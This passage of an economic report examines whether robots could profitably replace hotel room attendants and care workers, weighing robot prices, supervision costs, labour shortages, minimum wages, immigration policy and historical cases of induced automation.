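| Unitree H2 Plus | $100,000 | $44,800 | $62 | $37 |
| Figure 03, purchase | $130,000 | $56,400 | $75 | $44 |

The last two columns show the results if each robot could clean one room an hour and get 80 percent of them right, which none of them can do. They suggest that the price of the hardware is no longer the main obstacle. At NEO's subscription price, a robot with those abilities would nearly pay for itself at today's median wage. Supervision would then cost more than the robot, and even a free robot would pay for itself only if the wage were at least $12.50 an hour.

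A robot's low price can also fail to cover all the human labour it depends on. According to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*, 1X employees help NEO remotely with complex tasks at scheduled times, and 1X has to pay them from subscription fees or its investors' money. Over three years the subscription costs about $18,000, less than the purchase price. 1X set both prices for households, and a hotel that wanted several hours of expert help every day might not get the same terms.

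Figure's prices are hard to reconcile. A price of $130,000 spread over three years at 8 percent comes to about $4,200 a month before upkeep, roughly four times the subscription that Axios reports. Longport's *Figure CEO* quotes Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, as saying that a household could lease a Figure 03 for about $600 a month, a seventh of the $4,200. Figure may be building the robot for far less than $130,000, may expect it to last much longer than three years, or may be accepting losses to win customers. According to Gonzales, Figure says the robot costs substantially less to build than its predecessor but hasn't disclosed the amount.

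Gonzales also lists costs that buyers can easily miss, such as staff training, charging stations, safety procedures, software and downtime. If the $40,000 robot were out of action one day in five, its break-even wage would rise from $36 to $42. Gonzales argues that a $20,000 robot that constantly needs rescuing could cost more overall than a much pricier one that reliably finishes its shift.

The prices of robot cleaning services offer another check, because these companies sell cleaning instead of machines. Tau Robotics charged $30 an hour for its San Francisco pilot in August, and its robots cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News. Gatsby charged a flat $150 for a visit in which its robot worked for about three hours, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. At the median wage plus the example's 30 percent, an attendant who cleans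 two rooms an hour costs a hotel about $11 a room. If each robot cleaned one room an hour, Tau's price would be $30 a room and Gatsby's would be $50.

These prices may not cover the companies' costs. By December Tau usually sent two robots on each visit, each with its own operator. If it still charged $30 an hour for the visit, that would pay the two operators $15 an hour each and leave nothing for the robots.

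Prices in China are much lower. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* quotes a resident who found a three-hour session for 74 yuan (about $10.70), roughly half the price of a "manual-only" clean. The phrase "manual-only" suggests that a person still does some of the work. The developer, X Square, makes its own core components to reduce costs. At this price, robot cleaning undercuts labour that costs only about $7 an hour, at least while a new service is trying to attract customers, but X Square may not be making money.

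### The hours between check-out and check-in

As Rivière and Denain suggest, long hours can make up for slow work. If the example robot could clean rooms for 20 hours a day, its break-even wage would fall to about $18, even with only five robots per supervisor. But the gap between check-out and check-in is too short for a robot to work those hours in guest rooms, and it also means a hotel has to buy more robots.

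A hotel with four hours to clean 100 rooms after check-out would need 25 robots if each cleaned one room an hour, and they would cost $1 million. If the rooms could be cleaned at any time of day or night, five robots would be enough, at a cost of $200,000. Thirteen attendants could do the same work within the four hours and then go on to other duties or go home.

This problem also affects simpler machines. McLaren, which sells cleaning robots in partnership with SoftBank Robotics Australia, tells hotels that robots have to work around check-in and check-out peaks and "tight cleaning windows". Battery life limits working time further. NEO lasts four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025), so it could just cover the busiest period if it started fully charged and the work didn't drain the battery faster. Unitree's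 H2 lasts roughly three hours (*Media Monitor*, 2026) and would need a fresh battery or a recharge before the rooms were finished.

A hotel could lengthen the robots' working day by starting them on stay-over rooms when guests go down to breakfast and leaving rooms that nobody has booked for that night until later. The 5-hour day in the example allows for a little of this, but a 10-hour day would take a lot of reorganisation. Vacuuming at night would also wake guests in neighbouring rooms.

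Robots could also do other work at night, such as folding towels or cleaning corridors. Suppose the example robot did this for ten hours every night, and each hour was worth $3 to the hotel after the cost of supervision. That would bring in $10,500 a year, about half the robot's yearly cost, and the break-even wage for guest rooms would fall from $36 to about $25. This is a good argument for a general-purpose robot, provided no cheaper specialised machine can do the night work.

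Slow seasons, by contrast, raise the break-even wage, because a hotel pays for its robots whether or not it has guests but can give hourly staff fewer shifts. If it bought enough robots for its busiest days and used them at 70 percent of capacity over the year, the break-even wage would be $46. It would do better to buy only as many robots as it could keep busy all year and hire people for the peaks.

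The window is less of a problem in care homes, where residents need help with moving and using the toilet at all hours. But many want to get up, wash and dress at about the same time, so a home would still need enough robots for the morning rush.

### Turning saved minutes into lower costs

Most hotels will be considering a machine that does only part of a room attendant's job. Saving a few minutes per room reduces payroll only if the hotel changes its room quota or staffing.

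Aguilar-Escobar and colleagues timed housekeepers in a Seville hotel and found that vacuuming took 1.6 minutes a room. Suppose a robot takes over all the vacuuming in such a hotel, where ten attendants each have a quota of 19 rooms a day. Each attendant saves about half an hour a day. If the quota stays the same, the hotel still pays the same wages, and the robot is an added expense.

If the hotel raises the quota to 20, nine attendants can clean 180 rooms, and it still needs someone for the last ten. At 21 rooms each they could clean 189, but they would have to work slightly longer than they did without the robot. A hotel with a thousand rooms to clean could use the same time saving to employ about three fewer attendants, so large hotels have more to gain from small savings. This assumes that the robot needs no attention. If the attendant spends half a minute carrying it in and out, that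 uses up nearly a third of the time saved.

Adding the example's 30 percent to the median wage makes 1.6 minutes of an attendant's time worth about 59 cents. Over 19 rooms a day and 350 days, that comes to $3,900 a year, the most a hotel should pay for a machine that did all of one attendant's vacuuming. If the hotel doesn't change the quota, attendants could instead take their full lunch break, work less overtime or check rooms more carefully. These may be good reasons to buy the machine, but they won't reduce the wage bill.

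Corridors are a better prospect, because a robot can work there for hours without anyone moving it from room to room. RobotLAB, an American supplier of service robots, sells a vacuum designed for hotel corridors from $42,000, or leases it for $1,409 a month over three years. The lease comes to $16,900 a year, close to the $16,300 that the loan formula gives for the purchase price, so a three-year life and 8 percent interest are reasonable assumptions. At the median maid's wage, the lease pays for itself if the robot frees a little over two paid hours a day.

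RobotLAB's example is far more optimistic, comparing a robot leased for $1,800 a month with two overnight cleaners who cost $8,640, for a return of 380 percent. This return depends on the robot replacing both cleaners completely, though they presumably also empty bins, wipe surfaces and deal with spills. If the robot took over a quarter of their hours and the hotel cut their shifts to match, the saving would be $2,160 and the return 20 percent. If it took over less than about a fifth, the hotel would lose money. However, RobotLAB counts only wages, so it understates the cleaners' hourly cost.

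### Would robots replace better-paid workers first?

Klaas Koerten, the Hotelschool The Hague researcher, argues in Hospitality Net that housekeeping will be among the last jobs that humanoids take over. A manager who could buy a humanoid capable of any task would save the most by replacing the best-paid workers. Koerten also considers how hard each job is for a robot, and expects robots to start with work that is easy for them and well paid, such as high-tech assembly. They would spread to other jobs as they became cheaper and more capable, reaching hotel rooms and kitchens last because that work is difficult and badly paid.

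If a robot works half as fast as a person in both a factory and a hotel, it saves half an hour of labour for every hour it runs. That half hour is worth $20 for an assembly worker who costs $40 an hour, and about $11 for a room attendant paid the median wage. While robots are scarce, the factory can outbid the hotel for them.

*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) reaches a related result with a formal model, in which machines take over tasks of intermediate complexity and leave simpler ones to people when low-skilled wages are low and machines are expensive to use for the simple tasks. Housekeeping fits both conditions. In the model, minimum wages make this pattern less likely, which supports the idea that raising the lowest wages could lead employers to automate jobs they had left to people.

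Early sales are consistent with Koerten's order. Barclays estimates that about 15,000 humanoids went into use in 2025, 90 percent of them in industrial settings such as factories and warehouses, according to CBS News. But this is weak evidence about pay, because factories are also much easier places for robots to work.

Koerten's argument is strongest while manufacturers can't meet demand. Gonzales reports that Figure had delivered more than 350 of its latest robots by April 2026, from a production line that Figure says could make 12,000 a year. The United States alone has 860,670 maids and housekeeping cleaners. Once manufacturers can supply every buyer, a hotel no longer has to outbid a factory, and only its own break-even wage matters. Car makers would not bid for a specialised machine for cleaning bathrooms.

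The usual reply to Koerten is that an unfilled job costs the hotel more than the wage it saves, because the hotel can't sell a room that nobody has cleaned. If an empty room costs the hotel $80 in lost profit, the example robot would be well worth having at $23.50 for each room that needs no redoing, whatever attendants earn. Koerten himself mentions that hotels struggle with shortages and turnover, and that a robot doesn't get ill or leave for another career.

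But if a clean room is worth $80, the hotel could also afford to pay an attendant more than $100 an hour to clean it. A hotel that leaves the job vacant at $17 must have a reason for not offering more. One likely reason is that it would have to raise everyone's pay. Suppose it employs 15 attendants at $17 and could attract a sixteenth at $18. The new attendant costs $18 an hour and the other 15 cost an extra dollar each, so the hire adds $33 an hour to the wage bill. That is close to the robot's break-even wage of $36, although each attendant earns only $18.

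A shortage can therefore strengthen the case for a robot well before advertised wages reach the break-even level. This only applies on nights when the hotel would otherwise be full, because a hotel with spare rooms loses nothing by leaving a few uncleaned. The robot also needs people to supervise it and redo a fifth of its rooms, so a hotel that can't find staff may struggle to run it.

### Waiting for a cheaper robot

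A hotel may do better to wait even if it pays more than the break-even wage. Gonzales cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that by 2024 the cost of making a humanoid robot had fallen 40 percent, from a range of $50,000 to $250,000 down to a range of $30,000 to $150,000. A hotel that expects prices to keep falling has to count the loss in value of any robot it buys today.

On the loan assumptions above, a $40,000 robot is worth about $27,700 after a year. If new robots become 20 percent cheaper during that year, it is worth only $22,100, because buyers would value its remaining life at the new price. This adds about $5,500 to the cost of the first year of ownership and raises the break-even wage for that year from $36 to $42. At a wage of $39, the hotel would still make money by buying now, but it would make more by paying attendants for another year and then buying.

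A robot can lose value even if the price of new ones doesn't fall. Unitree's H2 cost $29,900 in August 2026, and *Media Monitor* lists the same price in October. It also reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, is taking deposits for a home robot projected to cost $20,000, with delivery in 2028 or later. 1X already charges the same amount for NEO. If a later robot still costs $20,000 but cleans twice as many rooms an hour, its cost per room is halved, and the owner of the older model loses as much as if the price had halved.

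Robots could also come to need less supervision. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that he expects to phase out the company's human technicians around 2028 or 2029. If one supervisor could watch 20 robots by then, the break-even wage for a 5-hour day would fall from $36 to $27. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that effective home cleaning would take another decade of science. A hotel can't tell who is right, and if it spends $1 million on 25 robots that turn out badly, it won't get the money back.

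But a hotel that waits gives up a year of savings, and it loses more if the shortage is already forcing it to leave rooms empty. If every hotel waited, robot makers wouldn't have the sales to bring down their costs or the recordings from real rooms to train better models. They therefore have a reason to offer early customers low prices, or subscriptions in which the manufacturer bears the risk of the robot becoming outdated. A hotel can also lease one or two robots and see how many rooms they finish between check-out and check-in before deciding on the other 23.

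## Are workers really scarce, and will they stay scarce?

A hotel manager who has advertised for months for a room attendant at $17 an hour without success will call it a labour shortage, but an economist would ask whether she had tried offering $20. If $20 would attract workers, a robot has to be cheaper than an attendant earning that wage, but if nobody would take the job at any wage the hotel could afford, the robot only has to be better than leaving rooms uncleaned.

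### Two meanings of shortage

When employers report a labour shortage, they usually mean that they have vacancies they cannot fill at the pay they offer. Economists mean that employers want more work at the current wage than people are willing to supply, and that the wage does not rise enough to close the gap. In a competitive market, the gap should close as hotels raise pay to outbid one another, which draws people from shops and restaurants and leads some hotels to manage with fewer attendants. A shortage can therefore last for years only if something holds the wage down, such as a fixed public budget or the employer's power over pay.

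Economists say a hotel has monopsony power when it could cut wages slightly and lose only some of its staff, perhaps because few other employers are nearby or the shifts fit around school hours.

The hotel in the earlier example could attract 15 attendants at $17 but had to pay everyone another dollar to hire a sixteenth. Suppose each attendant after the sixteenth also raises everyone's pay by a dollar, the hotel has enough work for 18, and each attendant's work is worth $32 an hour to it.

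| Hourly wage | Attendants it attracts | Vacancies | Hotel's gain per hour after wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 14 | 4 | $224 |
| $17 | 15 | 3 | $225 |
| $18 | 16 | 2 | $224 |
| $19 | 17 | 1 | $221 |
| $20 | 18 | 0 | $216 |

The hotel does best by paying its 15 attendants $17 an hour and leaving three jobs open. Its manager wants three more attendants at $17, because each would bring in $32 an hour. But to fill all three jobs, the hotel would have to pay all 18 attendants $20, which would add $105 an hour to the wage bill and bring in only $96. The vacancies can therefore last for years, even though enough people nearby would do the work for $20.

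In general, the cost of an extra hour of work is

w × (1 + 1/ε)

where w is the wage and ε is the percentage by which staff numbers grow when pay rises by 1 percent. At $17 in the example, ε is about 1.13, so an extra hour costs about $32. If workers moved freely between employers, ε would be very large and the extra hour would cost little more than the wage.

A minimum wage of $20 would fill this hotel's vacancies. The hotel would have to pay everyone $20 anyway, so the last three attendants would cost only $20 each and still bring in $32 each. If the minimum were above $32, the hotel would lose money on every attendant.

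Vacancies alone don't show whether a hotel is like this one or is in a town that has run out of workers. Pay is more informative, because employers competing for scarce workers should raise it quickly, and higher pay should then reduce vacancies.

### What hotels report

The most widely quoted figures on hotel staffing come from the American Hotel & Lodging Association (AHLA), the industry's main trade body in the United States. *Hotels Report Severe Staffing Shortages* (Maurer, 2022) reports that 87 percent of the hotels AHLA surveyed in September 2022 were short of staff and 36 percent were severely short. SHRM's *Hotels Are Offering Bigger Paychecks to Solve Shortages. Is It Working?* describes a later survey of 408 employers, in which the share short of staff had fallen to 67 percent, with 12 percent severely short. Housekeeping was the most critical need, and 48 percent ranked it first.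 Asian Hospitality's *AHLA* reports another survey in which 65 percent were short of staff and 9 percent severely short.

AHLA's *Rising Cost, Staffing Challenges Persist for Hotels* (2026) reports the latest survey, which covered 246 hoteliers in late February 2026. More than half said their properties were somewhat or severely understaffed, and 70 percent were offering higher wages to recruit and keep staff. More hoteliers cited labour costs (65 percent) than workforce shortages (42 percent) as a financial pressure.

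The American Hotel & Lodging Association (AHLA) lobbies for hotels, which gives it a reason to publicise staffing problems, and hotels that are struggling to recruit may be more likely to answer its surveys. Managers could also mean different things by "understaffed", such as leaving rooms uncleaned or paying too much overtime. The level of shortages reported in any one survey is therefore hard to interpret. The decline in reported shortages since 2022 is more believable, because the association would gain little from understating them.

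### How quickly vacancies fill

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counts a job as open if the position exists, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the business. The definition doesn't consider pay, so a hotel offering far too low a wage still adds to the count.

The table's first four columns show the Bureau's rates. The last column is the number of openings divided by the number of hires in a month, a rough measure of how long a job stays open.

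| Sector | Openings, July 2025 | Openings, July 2026 | Hires, July 2026 | Separations, July 2026 | Approximate time to fill a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | 5.6% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4 weeks |
| Health care and social assistance | 5.3% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 9 weeks |
| All jobs | 4.3% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6 weeks |

Hotels and restaurants had about the same share of jobs open as the rest of the economy, and they filled them faster. They have so many vacancies largely because so many workers leave, about 5.2 percent a month. At that rate, a business with 15 staff has to replace about nine a year, and if each replacement takes four weeks, it could be hiring for more than half the year. Health and social care employers lose a smaller share of their staff but take more than twice as long to replace them. Their openings rose over the year, while those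 in hotels and restaurants fell.

Separations include layoffs and retirements as well as quits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the quit rate for all jobs is 1.9 percent a month, and quits make up about three-fifths of all separations. Hotels account for only about 13 percent of employment in their sector, and restaurants for most of the rest, so room attendants could be harder to find than the sector's average suggests.

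The job openings rate for the whole economy rose to 4.6 percent in October, still below its March 2022 peak of 7.5 percent (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Finance and professional services led the increase, so it is not evidence of a new shortage in hotels. It also makes it unlikely that large numbers of displaced office workers have moved into cleaning so far.

### Room attendants' pay since 2019

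Between May 2019 and May 2025, the median pay of American maids and housekeeping cleaners rose 42.9 percent, from $24,850 to $35,510 a year. Wagedex, a website that compiles official wage data, calculates that the median occupation gained 24.5 percent. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so a typical maid's real pay rose about 14 percent, while real pay in the median occupation hardly changed.

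A separate household survey gives a similar result. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series on the St. Louis Fed's website, shows that median weekly pay for full-time maids rose from $490 in 2019 to $690 in 2025. That is a rise of about 12 percent after inflation, slightly more than the gain over the previous nineteen years. Pay rose only 1.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, less than inflation, though the yearly figures fluctuate.

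Employment of maids rose along with their pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 723,430 maids in May 2021, at a median of $13.84 an hour. Four years later it counted 860,670, or 19 percent more, at $17.07. Much of the increase came from hotels reopening after the pandemic, and minimum wages in many states and cities also pushed pay up. Still, the figures are consistent with a shortage that employers eased by raising pay, not with one that no affordable wage could fix.

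They are also consistent with employers having power over pay. Hotels may have raised wages only as far as they had to and left some vacancies open, as in the $17 example. To measure that power, researchers would need to know how many attendants an individual hotel gained or lost when it alone changed its pay, which national averages don't show.

### Ageing and immigration

Ageing populations leave both hotels and care homes with fewer people of working age to hire. Older people also need more care, so care homes are trying to expand while competing for these workers. Hotels don't have the same growth in demand. Wagedex lists projected employment growth of 0.4 percent for maids by 2034, while the Bureau expects 17 percent for home health and personal care aides.

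Immigration can change the supply of workers much faster. The National Women's Law Center (2025), an American advocacy group, calculates from a 2023 census survey that immigrant women hold 42.8 percent of maids' jobs, so the share held by all immigrants would be higher. The Hotel Association of New York City (HANYC, 2026) says immigrants make up about 85 percent of the city's hotel workforce.

Many of these workers are citizens or permanent residents, but others depend on permits that the government can withdraw. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. The Trump administration ended it for 13 of the 17 countries covered, according to Law360's *Employers In Bind As Noncitizen Workers Lose TPS*. ABC News' *Loss of work authorization sows confusion for Haitian immigrants, US employers* (2026) reports that this affected about one million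 people, including 350,000 Haitians. The Supreme Court allowed the terminations on 25 June 2026. The government extended Haitians' work permits a few days at a time for a month, then stopped in late July. A restaurant manager in Key West suspended six employees after checking the government website.

A Florida hospitality association asked for a transition period for Haitian and Syrian workers with Temporary Protected Status (Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Florida's hospitality industry seeks transition period for TPS workers*). HANYC estimates that the change affects 1,200 Haitians in New York's hotels, directly or indirectly. Care employers also stand to lose staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Immigration crackdown threatens Haitian caregivers and the seniors who rely on them*).

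National figures do not yet show a sharp fall in hotel staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accommodation* puts preliminary employment at 1,916,500 in September 2026, almost unchanged from June. KFF's *The Role of Immigrants in the U.S. Health Care Workforce* finds that the total number of immigrant workers held largely steady between January 2025 and April 2026. However, that period ended before the Haitians' permits lapsed, and the total includes naturalised citizens, whom these measures do not affect.

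Hotels and other lodgings employ 420,800 maids. If immigrant women hold 42.8 percent of those jobs and a tenth of them lost the right to work, employers would lose about 18,000 people. At the sector's usual turnover, more maids than that leave their jobs every month. But most people who leave one hotel can work for another, whereas people who lose their permits drop out of the legal workforce. The losses would also be concentrated in places like Miami and New York, so some hotels could face a severe shortage even if the national figures barely changed.

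The Center for Immigration Studies' *Jobs Americans Will Do*, from a group that favours lower immigration, reports that 76 percent of maids are native-born in five metropolitan areas with relatively few immigrants, including Pittsburgh and Nashville. This is good evidence that Americans will clean rooms, but weaker evidence that a Miami hotel could replace its attendants if it lost a third of them in a month, because Pittsburgh's hotels never depended on immigrants to the same extent and have had decades to recruit locally.

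### The work itself

People may also avoid the job because of the risk of injury. Buchanan and colleagues (2010), in *Occupational Injury Disparities in the US Hotel Industry*, analysed three years of injury logs from five unionised hotel companies. Housekeepers had 7.9 injuries per 100 worker-years, compared with 5.2 for all the hotel workers in the study. At that rate, a hotel with 15 full-time attendants would average just over one injury a year. Housekeepers also had the highest rate of musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and shoulder injuries.

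More recent official figures combine attendants with desk clerks and waiters. Injuries and illnesses that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to other work occurred at a rate of 2.3 per 100 full-time accommodation workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This rate excludes injuries that did not interrupt a worker's normal duties, so it cannot show whether housekeeping has become safer since the earlier study.

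Short hours also make the job less attractive. Non-managerial staff in accommodation worked an average of 30.1 hours a week in August 2026. A maid who worked those hours at the industry's median wage of $16.78 an hour would earn about $505 a week before tax. If a nearby warehouse or supermarket offers the same hourly pay with more hours and less bending, the hotel has to pay more per hour to compete. A hotel that reports a labour shortage may be offering a worse job than other employers do at the same wage.

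### Minimum wages and union contracts

Pay can also rise because a city council or a union has pushed it up, whether or not workers are scarce. In 2025 Los Angeles adopted a plan to raise the minimum for hotel and airport workers to $30 an hour by 2028, the year it hosts the Olympics. In May 2026 the council approved a delay until 2030. The law firm Jackson Lewis' *Los Angeles Amends Hotel Worker Minimum Wage Ordinance* (2026) sets out the new steps:

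| Date | Hotel minimum wage |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | $25.00 |
| 1 July 2027 | $25.50 |
| 1 July 2028 | $28.50 |
| 1 July 2029 | $29.00 |
| 1 January 2030 | $30.00 |

Hotels must also provide health benefits worth $4.25 an hour, rising to $6 in July 2027, or add the same amount to wages. An attendant without health cover therefore costs at least $29.25 an hour before payroll taxes.

The Los Angeles City Council delayed the minimum wage increase for tourism workers as part of a deal over the city's business tax. Business groups had collected enough signatures for a ballot measure to repeal the tax, and LAist's *LA City Council delays minimum wage increases for tourism workers* says the repeal could have financially ruined the city. The groups withdrew the measure after the council agreed to postpone the increase. Hotel workers called it a "shakedown". Macias (2026), in *LA delays $30 'Olympic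 wage' until after games*, reports that hotel owners had warned that the original schedule would cause layoffs.

Even the delayed schedule sets a minimum about 50% above the national median wage for hotel maids. The hypothetical $40,000 robot described earlier would break even at a wage of $24 an hour if it worked ten hours a day with one supervisor for every five robots, and at $27 if it worked five hours a day with one for every twenty. The Los Angeles minimum has already passed $24 and will pass $27 in 2028, although supervisors there would also earn more, which would raise the break-even wage, and the robot remains hypothetical. KPBS's *San Diego hospitality workers get a raise thanks to new wage ordinance* (2026) reports that San Diego is also phasing in a $25 minimum for some hospitality workers.

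In Britain, the minimum wage has done even more to set cleaners' pay, because so many earn it or slightly more. The government's *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates* shows the main adult rate rising from £8.21 in April 2019 to £12.71 in April 2026, a 55 percent increase. Prices rose by roughly a third over the same period. The qualifying age for the main rate also fell from 25 to 21.

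The next increase will be smaller, at 3.9 percent, and will take the rate to £13.21 in April 2027, when official forecasters expect inflation of 3.6 percent. Cominetti (2026) explains in *It's good to be flexible* that keeping the minimum at two-thirds of median pay would have required a rise of 5.7 percent. The government now treats that benchmark as a "key reference point" instead of a strict requirement, and the Low Pay Commission recommended a smaller rise because the job market was weak. A hotel that bought robots because it expected another 55 percent rise would be relying on political decisions as well as on the supply of cleaners.

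Unions cover a small part of the American industry. They represented 8.3 percent of accommodation workers in 2025, and the full-time workers among them had median earnings of $996 a week, compared with $887 for non-union workers. Unions don't account for all of this 12 percent gap, because they are strongest in expensive cities and large hotels. The gap was only about 7 percent a year earlier. Unions can win much larger increases where they are strong. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union negotiated five-year contracts with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn in 2023 that raised pay by about 32 percent over their term. Such contracts make future labour costs more predictable, which helps an employer decide whether a machine with a three-year life is worth buying.

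### Baumol's cost disease

Hotel wages can rise even if attendants clean no more rooms than before and plenty of people want the job. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet, which takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did when it was written. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a factory worker makes ten toasters an hour, a room attendant cleans two rooms an hour, and both earn $15. New machinery then doubles the factory's output per worker, and competition between factories doubles their workers' wages.

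| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage in both jobs | $15 | $30 |
| Toasters made per hour | 10 | 20 |
| Labour cost of a toaster | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Rooms cleaned per hour | 2 | 2 |
| Labour cost of a room | $7.50 | $15 |

If the hotel still paid $15, its attendants would leave for the factory, so it has to match the higher wage. The labour cost of cleaning a room therefore doubles, although the work has not changed. A robot is a manufactured product, so it should become cheaper relative to an attendant as factories improve. This supports the long-run case for service robots even without a labour shortage.

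The mechanism works only if attendants can get the better-paid jobs. Full-time maids' real pay grew by only about 11 percent between 2000 and 2019, even though American workers as a whole became much more productive, which suggests that many maids could not get those jobs. Recent figures show no steady improvement in hotel productivity, but the pandemic distorted them, and they cover the whole hotel rather than cleaning alone. The Bureau's measure of output per hour in accommodation rose by 26.9 percent in 2021 as guests returned, fell by about 11 percent over the next two years, and rose by 0.3 percent in 2024.

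### Japan's missing carers

The evidence for a lasting labour shortage is much stronger in Japan's care sector than in American hotels. People aged 65 and over made up 29.3 percent of Japan's population in 2024, and the working-age population is shrinking. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites an official projection that the country will be 570,000 care workers short by 2040. More than a decade ago, officials projected a shortage of about 380,000 by 2025. The sector has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese average.

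Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, probably about 14 percent more than the minimum wage, which officially averaged 848 yen that year. Eggleston and colleagues compare their pay with an average minimum of 902 yen, which gives a margin of 7 percent. Either margin is small when so many employers are competing for so few applicants and the work involves lifting people dozens of times a day. In a government survey, 14.3 percent of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

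Pay stayed so low partly because the government controls prices. Japan has had compulsory long-term care insurance since 2000, and the state sets the prices nursing homes receive for the care it covers. A home that is short of staff therefore cannot charge residents more to pay for higher wages. Homes compete on location and quality of care rather than on price.

Suppose a nursing home receives 1 million yen a day for its residents and spends 600,000 on wages. A 10 percent pay rise would cost 60,000 yen a day. A hotel could try to cover that by raising its room rates by 6 percent, but the nursing home has few ways to find the money. It has few empty beds to fill, because custodial homes are already about 97 percent full. It can't employ far fewer carers, because the law requires a minimum ratio of staff to residents. Unless it can cut other costs or draw on its savings, the home has to keep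 wages low and go on advertising for staff.

Economists would call this a shortage because something outside the market stops the wage from rising to meet demand. The government could ease it by raising the prices it pays, at the expense of taxpayers and insurance premium payers. It is uncertain how many more carers that would attract, because other employers are competing for the same shrinking workforce and would probably raise their pay too. The projection of 570,000 therefore depends partly on future policy, but unlike the hotel shortage of 2022, it also depends on ageing, which is already under way and no employer can reverse.

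The same price controls complicate the case for robots. A nursing home that can't raise its prices to cover higher wages can't raise them to cover the cost of a robot either, so it may be badly short of staff and still unable to afford one. Japan's government has responded by subsidising care robots. In 2017 the subsidy typically covered half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

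## Do higher wages and scarcer workers lead employers to automate?

When workers become scarce or expensive, employers may buy existing machines. Inventors may also develop new ones, because a machine that replaces expensive labour is worth more to buyers. Economists call this second response induced innovation. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used it to explain why technology advanced so fast in the nineteenth-century United States, where workers were scarcer than in Britain.

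Because no robot on sale can clean a whole guest room, the case for robot housekeepers depends mostly on inventing new machines. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, point out that a surge in purchases ends once every firm has the machine, while inventions can build on one another for decades.

In theory, scarce labour could also discourage invention. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, explains that the effect depends on what the new technology does. A tomato harvester replaces pickers, so it is worth more when pickers are hard to find. A fertiliser makes each farm worker more productive, so it is worth less when there are fewer workers. In a hotel, a bed-making robot would resemble the harvester, and a better scrubbing tool would be more like the fertiliser.

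### Ageing countries and factory robots

Several countries that are ageing quickly have more industrial robots per worker than the United States. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 for every thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and Japan 13.8, while the United States had 8.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, estimated how much ageing contributed to such differences by comparing 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the change in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55.

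Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries. An increase of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about three per country over the same period. On this estimate, the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would be half as large if the two countries were ageing at the same rate.

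Countries that age quickly may differ from others in many ways, and migration can change a country's age structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and got very similar results. This makes it unlikely that robots were causing the ageing, but it doesn't rule out every other difference between the countries as an explanation.

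Their explanation is that people tend to leave heavy manual work as they get older, so an ageing country runs short of production workers and has to pay them more. The pattern across industries supports this. A 10-point increase in ageing led to about 0.25 extra robots a year per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on people under 56, compared with 0.05 in textiles, which rely on them much less. Ageing also had a larger effect in industries whose work suited robots, such as metal products, than in agriculture.

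Acemoglu and Restrepo limit their conclusion to industrial automation. They found no sign that ageing countries imported more laundry machines or vending machines, which are closer to the equipment a hotel might buy. But washing machines were already common in most rich countries, so ageing may have given people little reason to buy more.

### Farms without the braceros

Ageing shrinks a workforce over decades, but the US government removed a large group of farm workers almost at once when it ended the Bracero programme on 31 December 1964. The programme had brought Mexican labourers to American farms on seasonal contracts, nearly half a million a year at its height. The government ended it mainly to improve pay and job prospects for American farm workers.

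In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2017), Clemens, Lewis and Postel compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. They first calculated how much pay should have risen if farmers had kept growing the same crops in the same way. In a state where braceros made up 30 percent of seasonal workers, the predicted rise was about 12 percent, or 3 percent if farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used.

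After the bracero programme ended, pay in the most affected states rose no faster than elsewhere, and farmers there did not hire more Americans. Illegal re-entry by the same Mexican workers probably does not explain this. Officials recorded more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

Farmers instead changed their methods where possible and otherwise grew less. The table shows how output changed in the states that lost the most workers, relative to other states.

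| Crop | Machinery available in 1964 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | A harvester, on sale since the late 1950s but little used | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | Mechanical harvesters | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beet | Machines for part of the work | Larger and longer fall |
| Six other major crops | Nothing comparable | Large, lasting falls in five of the six |

The tomato harvester roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest. Californian growers largely ignored it while they could hire Mexican guest workers under the bracero programme, and adopted it very quickly once the programme ended. Growers in Ohio, which the end of the programme did not affect, did not switch suddenly. Even in California, the machine was too rough for delicate tomatoes sold fresh.

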